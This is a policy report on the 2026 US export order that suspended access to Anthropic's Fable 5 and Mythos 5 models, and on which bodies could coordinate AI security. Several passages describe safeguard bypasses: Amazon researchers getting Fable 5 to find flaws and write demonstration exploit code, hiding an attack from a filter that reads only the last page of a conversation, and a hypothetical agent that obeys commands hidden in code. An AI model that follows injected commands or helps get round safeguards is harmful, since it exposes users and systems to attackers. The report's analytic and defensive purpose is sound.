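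Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic announced the shutdown on 12 June in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), though Chatham House dates it to 13 June.

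| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public, worldwide | Selected Glasswing members |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | About 100 approved organisations, all American |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved American organisations, with other Glasswing members to follow |

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. It removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations listed in an annex and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). By then, access depended more on a user's employer than on their nationality. A Canadian engineer at a listed American company could use the model, but Canada's own cyber agency could not. The same day, OpenAI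 announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. According to DW, his letter linked the decision to promises by Anthropic, including one to look for and deal with security risks. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised to give American officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, tell them promptly about serious ways around those safeguards, and supply computing power for government research. It made no equivalent promises to allied governments, though it hoped the arrangement might become a template for coordination between countries.

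Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Foreign members of Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over when to readmit them. The government no longer required a licence, so the delay seems to have rested on an informal understanding. Allies would find that harder to challenge than an order, because they could not read its terms or contest it in court.

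### A licence requirement in a private letter

Export rules normally list which goods need a licence for which destinations. The Commerce Department can also send a single company what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, telling it that certain transactions need a licence. The department has used these letters fairly often for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). It keeps the letters private and often sends them before issuing a public rule.

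In a typical letter, the department might tell a manufacturer that it needs a licence to ship one type of machine to one factory in Shanghai. This lets the department act quickly when a shipment is imminent, because it doesn't have to draft a regulation first.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

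The lawyers' main difficulty was the number of people the letter covered. The regulation concerns military intelligence services in named countries, but the letter applied to every foreign national in every country. A nurse in Auckland using Fable 5 to draft a staff rota needed the same licence as a Chinese intelligence officer. Mayer Brown called a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent", and Harvard Law Review noted that Lutnick hadn't explained which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

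A worldwide rule has some merit, because anyone can reach a model over the internet and a Chinese agency could open an account through a company in London as easily as through one in Singapore. The American agencies' September advisory on distillation described resellers that specialise in this. But a determined agency could also use a front company that is American on paper, which a rule about foreigners would miss. An exemption for allied governments would have left a much smaller gap than one for everyone in allied countries, because a developer can verify a few dozen agencies by hand.

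It was also unclear whether anything had been exported. A customer of Fable 5 sends text to Anthropic's computers and receives text back, and the model weights never move. The Commerce Department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export as long as the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access, and this suggests that the department didn't already have it. An AI export rule issued in January 2025, which the Trump administration never enforced, had covered model weights, while the June letter applied to the models themselves and their use.

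On 18 June, in a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office, members of Congress asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the act's requirements for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, addressed the question about consultation at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reported his testimony that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an is-informed letter.

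Legion LegalTech, an American customer, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, according to The Next Web (2026). Its employees in Canada count as foreign users even though they work for an American firm. The company argued that the department had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the order a week later, while the case was still pending.

The government has kept the option of another cut-off. Kessler told the committee that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the procedure in the June executive order. Early government access is therefore formally voluntary, but a developer that refuses it has reason to fear an export order. The government didn't need any ally's consent for this, and the same tools would work on any American developer with foreign customers.

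### Why the government acted, and how Anthropic replied

The government has given several reasons. In his letter, Lutnick warned that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters report in iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He gave no supporting facts, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The official who spoke to Axios was more specific, saying that another company had claimed to have found a way around the safeguards and that the government wanted the models locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until it had strengthened its own national security systems.

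The other company was Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that an attacker might exploit and, in one case, to write code showing how. Officials feared that such a bypass would give users of the public model the abilities of the restricted one. The fear made sense, because only the safeguards keep the public from using the model's full hacking ability.

Anthropic replied that this particular bypass had revealed nothing dangerous. In its tests, weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download. If that is right, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners could not have kept this ability from China's military.

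That deals well with Amazon's finding but less well with the broader worry. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. A minor gap can be an early sign of a bigger one. But Anthropic argued that every developer's safeguards have minor gaps, so withdrawing a model over one would stop nearly all new releases. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

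The two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a bypass has to be before a model should come off the market. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would give each bypass a score on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little skill and effort it takes to use
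- how easily other people could find it

Amazon's finding would presumably have scored close to zero on the first point, since other models could do the same. If the scale had existed on 12 June, officials would at least have had to explain why a low score justified a worldwide ban. But the companies are writing the scale for themselves, and Anthropic mentioned no allied agency among its partners.

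To get the models back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also causes more refusals of harmless programming requests, and if the company is right that the technique was harmless, it is doubtful that blocking it adds much safety. Anthropic says that CAISI, the US government's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

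### What the allies knew

No public document shows that the United States told Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand about the order in advance. No official from any of the five governments has publicly described a warning, and none appears to have publicly denied one. Agencies could have spoken privately, but the known timeline suggests they had little time to do so. Anthropic itself learned of the order about an hour and a half before it had to comply. The law also did not require the Commerce Department to involve the State Department, which would normally deal with foreign governments.

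The allies' behaviour suggests that the order surprised them. The British government spent the following weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. A government with good warning would probably have tried this earlier. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that other officials had indicated any relaxation would more likely apply to every country. The order ended for every country two weeks later. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, complained that "the most advanced AI in the world was cut off for everyone in Britain".

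The public record of which allied agencies lost access is also thin:

| Organisation | What is public |
|---|---|
| NSA (United States) | Some analysts and testers lost Mythos 5 |
| AI Security Institute (United Kingdom) | Helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release; its access on 12 June is not public |
| National Cyber Security Centre (New Zealand) | Wrote in June that it was using frontier models, without naming them |
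| Cyber agencies of Australia, Canada and the UK | Nothing specific |
| European Union | Received an offer of Mythos in early June and lost it days later |

The NSA is the only Five Eyes intelligence agency publicly known to have lost access to Mythos 5. Its testers had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in the government's internal networks. They were authorized to use it through Glasswing, so they lost access along with everyone else, though Defense One's sources thought the agency might still be able to use older versions. Allied agencies may have lost as much or more. Chatham House says the ban covered cyber defenders in partner countries, but it doesn't name them.

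The immediate harm to ordinary users in allied countries was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and customers could switch to Anthropic's previous model. The Next Web wrote that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work, but few hospitals can have come to depend on it so quickly. The loss of Mythos 5 mattered more, since defenders were using it to find flaws before attackers did. More than 80 cyber security leaders signed an open letter making this argument.

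Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, gave the fullest response of any allied leader. On 14 June, on his way to the G7 summit in France, he told reporters in Ireland that the episode showed the danger of relying on a few American suppliers. He said nobody had done anything wrong so far, but "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Carney, a former central banker, also compared the situation to the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis (The Next Web, *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). He proposed having more suppliers, and several allied governments have since promoted national models for the same reason.

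In those reported remarks, Carney treated the cut-off as a supplier's failure, much as a bank would treat the loss of a data centre, which suggests he didn't think Canada had any right to the models. He also did not accuse Washington of breaking a promise to an ally or complain that nobody had warned him, though he may have been tactful because a trade agreement was up for renewal that summer.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that European leaders met Trump and the heads of several AI companies at the G7 summit but didn't discuss the order. Governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give certain countries access to the most advanced models, but announced no result. The Five Eyes cyber agencies issued their joint warning about frontier models on 22 June, ten days into the ban, as Davies noted in *AI cyber threat is 'months, not years' away, Western intelligence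 agencies warn*. They urged organisations to use AI for defence, although none of those organisations could buy the most capable model at the time.

### What ministers promised in August

The interior and security ministers of the five countries met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August for the Five Country Ministerial. Their communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), has a short section on AI. The ministers committed to work more closely with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models". They also discussed which characteristics of a model "may require additional government scrutiny". The communiqué doesn't refer to the June order.

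Both phrases address what went wrong in June, but neither is specific enough to have changed what happened. The ministers didn't say who should get access, how soon counts as "timely", or what happens if one of the five governments forbids access. They also didn't list any characteristics or name a body to apply them. The ability to break into networks must have been an obvious one to list, but the American threshold for it is classified, so the ministers may not have been free to publish it.

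The communiqué's wording on access seems to come from the American executive order of June. The order gives trusted partners early access "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". In the communiqué, the purpose of timely access is "to support secure innovation and strengthen cyber security". If the ministers borrowed the phrase, they may have meant only that allied organisations could apply to join the American scheme. Joining would be useful to the organisations admitted, but American officials and the developers would still decide which ones to admit.

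AI was the first subject in the ministers' previous communiqué on the topic, the UK government's *Five Country Ministerial 2024 Communique* (2024). Its concerns and promises differ from those in the new one.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern in the AI section | People using AI to produce disinformation, malware, and terrorist or abusive material | Malicious use in general, and models that may need scrutiny |
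| Access to models | Not mentioned | "Timely access", through work with industry |
| Standards | A commitment to help shape international standards for AI | Not mentioned |
| Work between governments | Sharing information on national rules and aligning their approaches | Comparing lessons from crisis exercises and discussing model characteristics |

In two years, the ministers shifted their focus from how people use AI to the models themselves, which is progress for anyone who wants rules for frontier developers. But they also dropped their 2024 promise to "ensure our shared values shape international standards and governance for AI", and nothing in the 2026 text replaces it. They might have cut it to save space, since both documents are short. Keeping it would also have been awkward, because the Trump administration prefers bilateral arrangements to international rules on AI, as Chatham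 House observes.

The promise on access is also weak because it concerns ministers' work with companies. Anthropic was willing to serve allied customers in June, but the US government had forbidden it, so a better relationship between the company and the Australian government wouldn't have helped. After the June events, researchers at the University of Surrey recommended that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. The Sydney meeting was an opportunity to start on such a guarantee, but the people there were responsible for borders, policing and domestic security, whereas the order had come from the Commerce Department.

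The United States could have handled the cut-off better with a modest promise to tell the four allied cyber agencies before restricting foreign access to a model, and to decide within a few days whether they could keep their access. Washington could still have imposed the restriction, and agencies trusted with intercepted communications can presumably be trusted to keep the plan secret for a few hours.

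### A failed channel, or the wrong one?

The cut-off can be read as a failure of the Five Eyes. The five countries' cyber agencies had been writing about AI security together for more than two years, and in June they were preparing a joint warning about the kind of model that the US government then withheld from the other four. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test the safeguards at issue, so the British government already had its own evidence about them. If membership didn't get the other four a phone call or an exemption then, it is hard to see how it would help them in a more serious dispute over AI.

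The evidence on the 12 June decision better fits another explanation, however, that the partnership played no part in it. The Commerce Department acted under export law, which did not require approval from the Defense Department, let alone from allies. The order disrupted the work of the NSA, the alliance's largest member, so the alliance could hardly be expected to protect the British from it. The UKUSA agreement also does not cover access to commercial models. According to City AM, the original aim was to make Anthropic withdraw the models entirely, and Britain and Europe were not the target. Export law gives officials power over foreigners' access, so a ban on foreigners may have been the quickest lawful-looking way to get the models taken down for everybody.

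This explanation is less convincing for the letter of 26 June. By then, officials had had two weeks to decide whom they trusted, and they had drawn up a list of about 100 organisations. They could have added GCHQ and the other allied agencies in a few lines of an annex. The NSA has worked with those agencies for decades and could have vouched for them. It isn't publicly known whether the NSA tried and the Commerce Department refused, in which case the alliance did what it could, or whether nobody at the NSA thought it was their job, in which case the alliance failed to do something it could have done.

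The executive order gives the NSA a larger role in the next decision of this kind, because its director now determines which models the early access scheme covers. For the first time, an agency that has long shared intelligence with allies has a formal say over frontier models. But the order does not require the director to consult allies, and the Commerce Department can still send a letter without asking the NSA.

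Allies can also be denied access without a government order. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, six days after ministers in Sydney promised timely access, without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing, although similar American organisations had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* attributes this to the Financial Times. Nobody was responsible for enforcing the ministers' promise. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, called the episode "just the start of what is to come". The export controls had ended two months earlier, but Anthropic may have been wary of provoking Washington again, or it may have had an ordinary commercial or technical reason.

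## Which other bodies could coordinate AI security, and how do they compare?

Several bodies outside the Five Eyes already coordinate some part of AI security. One of them, Britain's AI Security Institute, tests models only by agreement, so Anthropic could launch Mythos 5.1 without showing it to the institute first. When developers do agree, the institute gets far more access to their models than a customer would. Other bodies agree on testing methods or write auditable standards, and the EU's AI Office can fine developers.

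### Institutes that test models

The British and American institutes have worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix weaknesses in the companies' systems. Both companies gave the British institute details of their safeguards and tools that aren't public, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Such details save testers a lot of time. For example, if a filter reads only the last page of a conversation, a tester who knows this can hide an attack on an earlier page, while an outsider might need thousands of attempts to find the gap.

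On 5 May 2026, the American institute, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The institute had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with few or no safeguards, because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to discuss hacking. Staff from elsewhere in government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Testers with security clearances could therefore check whether a model can reproduce an attack method that only the NSA knows, which nobody could put in a public test.

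These tests measure models but don't set requirements for them. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the American institute, which the two had announced 20 months earlier. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. About 30 frontier models typically got half of them right, and they answered most of the questions they identified as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale's head of policy said it was up to the government to decide what to do about such results.

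The American institute is also in a weak position. It has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but no permanent director, and it has stopped publishing its research. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Former officials said its staff had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. The administration planned to move three senior officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Closer ties to the president might bring the centre more money, but critics fear that political staff could soften its findings. In June a House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI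 security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Other governments are building their own links. On 25 May, Britain and Australia agreed that their institutes would share information about frontier models, do research together and possibly exchange staff, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Australia was still setting up its institute, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), so Britain will probably contribute more at first. Neither government's summary mentions access to models, which the two governments couldn't have promised each other because it depends on the developers and, as events in June showed, on the US government.

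### Common methods and a list of ingredients

Institutes can test the same model and report different results if they allow it different numbers of attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in one attempt out of five. An institute that allows one attempt will report a 20% chance of success. One that allows ten independent attempts will report 89%, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.8 to the power of ten, or 11%. Both figures are correct, but a minister who reads only the percentages might think the model had improved.

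The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as a group of AI safety institutes and has since concentrated on the science of testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. New Zealand is the only Five Eyes country outside it.

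In February 2026, the Network's members agreed on principles for the objectives, transparency and reproducibility of tests. They did not settle what information to share or how to evaluate whole systems as well as models, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). Evaluating whole systems matters a good deal for agents, because their safety depends on their tools and permissions. In July the Network published guidance on automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, scores each answer. The guidance is for outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses, according to the Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

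The G7's cyber security working group has taken on a narrower task. Its members are agencies from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK, the US and the EU. On 12 May 2026 they published the minimum contents of a "software bill of materials" for AI, a list of everything that goes into a system. These contents fall into seven groups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*.

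Such a list is most useful when someone discovers a faulty component. If a popular program for loading model files turns out to have a flaw, a hospital can search its lists for the program's name and version instead of asking every supplier. Ordinary software lists aren't enough for AI, because two systems with identical code can behave differently if their developers trained them on different data. In 2023, CISA argued that the lists should include models and data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026).

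The Italian and German cyber agencies negotiated the document, according to *G7*, a notice from ANSSI, their French counterpart. It was published 11 months after the group's first paper on the idea, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It is voluntary, but it is easier to check than most of the Five Eyes agencies' advice, because a buyer can see whether a supplier has filled in each element. It could also help companies meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). But the list's accuracy depends on the supplier, and even a complete list would not show how well a developer guards its weights.

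### Standards bodies and the EU's AI Office

NIST, ISO and ETSI can write requirements precise enough to audit. In 2023 ISO, which has members from more than 160 countries, published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Independent auditors can certify a company against it, but it covers how an organisation runs its AI work and doesn't specify a level of protection against spies. Standards such as ETSI's EN 304 223 take a long time to write, partly because so many people can object to a draft, as the delegates who rejected Simon and Speck did. Being open to objections also makes the finished standard easier to accept in countries that distrust the NSA.

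The European AI Office has enforcement powers over AI developers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and refusing a request for information is enough for a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

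Developers must also notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The AI Act requires them to provide adequate cyber security for these models and the hardware that holds them. The EU therefore already has a binding duty to protect model weights, while the Five Eyes countries could create one only through their own laws. However, "adequate" does not specify a level of security, so a developer and a regulator could disagree for years about what it means.

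The AI Office may struggle to use its powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and later, but not the Office's powers over model developers. Those powers apply to companies that offer models in the EU, so they may not cover a model that an American laboratory uses only for its own research, which is the kind most likely to need SL5 protection first.

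### NATO and AUKUS

NATO's 32 members already protect one another's classified material under common rules, and they agree technical standards so that their forces can work together. They could extend both to AI models on military networks. But NATO decides by consensus, and its rules apply to a private developer only through a member's contracts.

AUKUS is smaller and could move faster. Its three members cooperate on military technology, including AI, and in 2024 the United States eased its export rules for Australia and Britain to support the pact. The easier rules didn't help either country in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic covered all foreigners. Canada and New Zealand are outside AUKUS, so they would need a separate arrangement.

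### What developers arrange among themselves

The Frontier Model Forum has six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director, Meserole (2026). In February 2026, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had used their information-sharing agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks and improved safety methods. In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would also use the Forum to share information about Chinese copying, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026).

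The Forum doesn't include every frontier developer. xAI, for instance, has an agreement with the American institute but isn't a member. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier companies and to set up more channels with governments.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also discussed a body with more authority. In September, OpenAI said the three companies were working on a standards organisation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They modelled it on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American brokers. FINRA can discipline brokers effectively because American law generally requires them to join. Without a similar law for AI, a developer that disliked a ruling could leave the new organisation.

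OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). They promised internal risk reviews, outside audits, and boards that would examine the auditors' reports (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, 2026). In early November, the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor these promises. In August, it had also finalised a voluntary framework for testing models without releasing the text (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Without the text, an allied government can't ask its own suppliers to follow the framework.

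### How they compare

The ratings in the table are rough judgments, each with the main fact behind it.

| Body | Secret intelligence | Technical access to models | Speed | Binding force | Number of states | Public accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes cyber agencies | High: five of the six belong to signals intelligence services | Medium: the NSA has tested with Mythos 5, but lost it in June | Medium: two joint AI documents within eight weeks in 2026, but some hacking alerts years after the break-ins | None: the guidance is advisory | 5, with up to 18 signing | Medium: public texts, private drafting |
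| British and American AI institutes | Medium: the US agreements allow classified testing | High: more than 40 American evaluations by May 2026 | High: they can test before release | None: developers take part voluntarily | 2 | Medium: the British institute publishes research, but the American one has stopped |
| International Network | Low: it works on openly published methods | Low: it agrees methods, and its members do the testing | Medium: five months from principles to guidance | None: it publishes best practice | 9, plus the EU | High: it publishes open questions as well as agreements |
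| G7 cyber security group | Low: its list of components needs no secrets | Low: suppliers describe their own systems | Medium: 11 months from first paper to list | None: the list is voluntary | 7, plus the EU | Medium: public text, private negotiation |
| NIST, ISO and ETSI | Low: outsiders must be able to read a standard | Low, except at NIST, which houses the American institute | Low: just over two years for ETSI's AI standard | Medium: laws and contracts can require a standard | From 1 (NIST) to more than 160 (ISO) | High: NIST invites comments, and national bodies vote on European standards |
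| EU AI Office | Low: the EU has no signals intelligence service | High: it can demand access for evaluation | Medium: enforcement began a year after developers' duties | High: fines of up to 3% of turnover | 27 | High: it applies a public law, and companies can go to court |
| NATO and AUKUS | Medium: they depend on what members supply | Low: neither has a public programme for testing frontier models | Low for NATO, which needs consensus, and medium for AUKUS, with three members | Low: their rules bind governments | 32 and 3 | Low: members keep much of the work secret |
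| Frontier Model Forum | Low: no government belongs to its agreement | High: its members own the models | High: companies can share a jailbreak without declassifying it | Low: the agreement is voluntary | None, as its members are companies | Low: members share information in confidence |

The AI Office has the strongest legal powers but very little secret intelligence. It could order a developer to fix a weakness, but it might never hear that a foreign intelligence service was using it. The Five Eyes agencies have the intelligence but lack comparable legal powers. The high ratings for technical access also need qualification. The AI Office has had its right of access only since August, whereas the American institute has been testing models for much longer. Members of the Forum know their own models in detail but see only what competitors choose to show them.

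The Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues that governments and companies should keep information sharing, incident reporting and incident response separate. A company normally reports to an authority after an incident, within a set period. Response happens during the incident, and information has to travel in several directions at once. Two hypothetical cases show how differently these jobs would be divided among the bodies in the table.

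### A weakness in a widely used agent

Suppose a university researcher discovers that a popular programming agent obeys commands hidden in any code it reads, and she tells the developer. The developer would act first because it can change the agent on its own servers. It might have a filter ready within a day, but customers who run part of the software themselves would also need to install an update.

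The same trick may work on competitors' agents. The developer can send examples to the other members of the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement covers inputs designed to mislead a model. xAI is not a member, so someone would have to tell it separately. The developer could also ask the British or American institute to attack the repaired agent, since the engineers who write a fix often miss ways around it.

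Next, the developer would tell a cyber agency such as CISA or NCSC-UK, which could warn other organisations and pass the details to its Five Eyes partners. The researcher's finding isn't classified, so nobody needs a foreign agency's consent to share it. A bank may not know that its help desk software contains the agent, but a component list from the supplier would show it. The AI Office could demand the developer's records if the fix seemed inadequate. The International Network might add the trick to its testing advice months later, and a standards body might take a year or more to write a requirement.

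If the NSA found the weakness first, the conflict between its two missions could delay all of this. The developer wouldn't know about the weakness until the agency decided to disclose it.

### A warning of weight theft

Now suppose the Australian Signals Directorate intercepts a message from a foreign spy who has recruited a technician at an American data centre. The technician plans to copy a frontier model's weights within ten days. The developer and the AI institutes have no way of knowing this, so the intelligence agencies would have to act first:

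1. The directorate sends the report to the NSA, as UKUSA requires.
2. The NSA asks for permission to warn the developer, and the directorate approves a tearline.
3. The FBI takes the warning to a few people at the company.
4. The developer blocks transfers of the weights and checks recent ones, while the FBI looks for the technician.

The second step could decide the outcome. If approval took three days and the company needed two more to search its records, half the available time would be gone.

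Other developers might be using the same data centre. The Forum's agreement covers attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, but the first company couldn't pass on this warning without Australia's consent. The AI institutes would have no automatic right to it either, even if they were testing the model. If the data centre were in Britain, the NSA would also have to involve the British services, which would probably have received the report directly from Australia.

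The AI Office would probably learn of the theft last, and perhaps only if it succeeded. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to send an initial report within five days of learning about a serious security breach, such as the theft of model weights. The FBI might want the company to keep quiet for longer to avoid alerting the thief.

If the developer noticed the theft first, it would call the FBI, and the NSA would search its intercepts for whoever had the file. An allied agency might be the only one watching the server where the thief stored the file, but its analysts wouldn't know what to look for until the US government or the developer told them.

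## Who is left out, and what follows?

A thief could just as easily keep a stolen model on a server in Seoul, Santiago or Shanghai, where the authorities don't routinely receive Five Eyes intelligence. Countries outside the partnership can read the joint guidance, but few of them helped to write it, and they receive secret warnings case by case or not at all. Membership does not guarantee access to frontier models, since British users lost it along with Brazilian ones under the June export order.

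### What each group lacks

| Group | Published advice | Secret warnings | A say in drafting | Access to frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close allies outside the Five Eyes, such as Germany, France, Japan and South Korea | Available | Case by case | Sometimes, as co-signers | Usually, but the US can stop it |
| States with key suppliers or data centres, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands | Available | Case by case | Seldom | Usually, but the US can stop it |
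| States that mainly use AI, such as Chile and Kenya | Available, but hard to follow without security staff | Probably rare | Very little | Usually, for those who can pay |
| Rivals, above all China | Available | None | None | Officially blocked by American developers |

Close allies mainly miss out on routine warnings. Germany, Japan, France and South Korea have all co-signed some of the joint AI documents, but signing doesn't entitle them to the intelligence behind the advice. If Australia uncovered a plot against a laboratory in Tokyo, Japan would hear about it only if Australia chose to share the information.

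Some members are building their own links with these countries. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, said the UK would work on AI security with France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Of the three, only Canada is in the Five Eyes. Relations between the United States and the EU are less developed. *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, a RAND study (Giambertoni, 2026), finds that the two have working channels for dialogue, research and investment, but no lasting AI partnership that would shield either side from sudden political changes. It recommends starting with compatible testing and standards, and secure supplies of the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, because both would be useful however AI develops.

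States with key suppliers have more to bargain with. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) lists six places that dominate the supply of AI hardware outside China: the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. Only the United States is in the Five Eyes. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, but it signed none of the six joint AI documents. A spy who tampered with chips at the factory could bypass many of a data centre's defences, so developers in California benefit when Taiwanese companies receive good warnings.

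Countries that mainly use AI rather than build it can read the advice but often can't follow it. For example, a water company with one computer technician can't keep a signed log of every dataset or hire experts to test its systems by attacking them. Chile and Nigeria signed the 2023 guidelines, but no African or Latin American agency signed any of the five later documents.

China has access only to the published advice, largely because the other governments want to keep it out of the rest. But Chinese laboratories also hold model weights that criminals might steal, and a malicious email could mislead an AI agent in a Chinese hospital as easily as one in Sydney.

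### The argument for a small club

The case for starting with a few countries rests on three premises. Protecting AI from hostile states involves secrets, which governments share only with partners they trust. Trust is easier to build and keep among a few members. If these countries write good standards, others will adopt them later.

Zelikow and colleagues develop this into a set of circles. They wrote for the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, shortly before the second Trump administration took office.

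| Circle | Members | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Defence coalition | The United States and Britain at first, then selected allies | Secretly study what enemies could do with AI, and prepare countermeasures |
| Suppliers' group | Countries that control AI hardware | Possibly, share the benefits of AI with countries that accept safeguards |
| Community of AI safety institutes | Any country with an institute, including China | Discuss common safety problems |
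| Scientific panel | As many countries as possible | Agree on the evidence |

The circles let a country take part in some work without seeing all of it. Zelikow and colleagues compare this with nuclear policy, where allies plan their defence together and also belong to a wider group of nuclear suppliers. They don't endorse a particular design for the suppliers' group, because governments hadn't yet decided how to deal with the companies that control the technology.

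The premise that sharing secrets requires trust is strongest for the defence coalition, whose work would go well beyond testing commercial products. Its researchers would deliberately train models to do harm, to learn what an enemy could build and how to detect it. Zelikow and colleagues compare this to vaccine research, in which scientists have to handle the pathogen. Nobody would want thirty governments to have copies of such a model.

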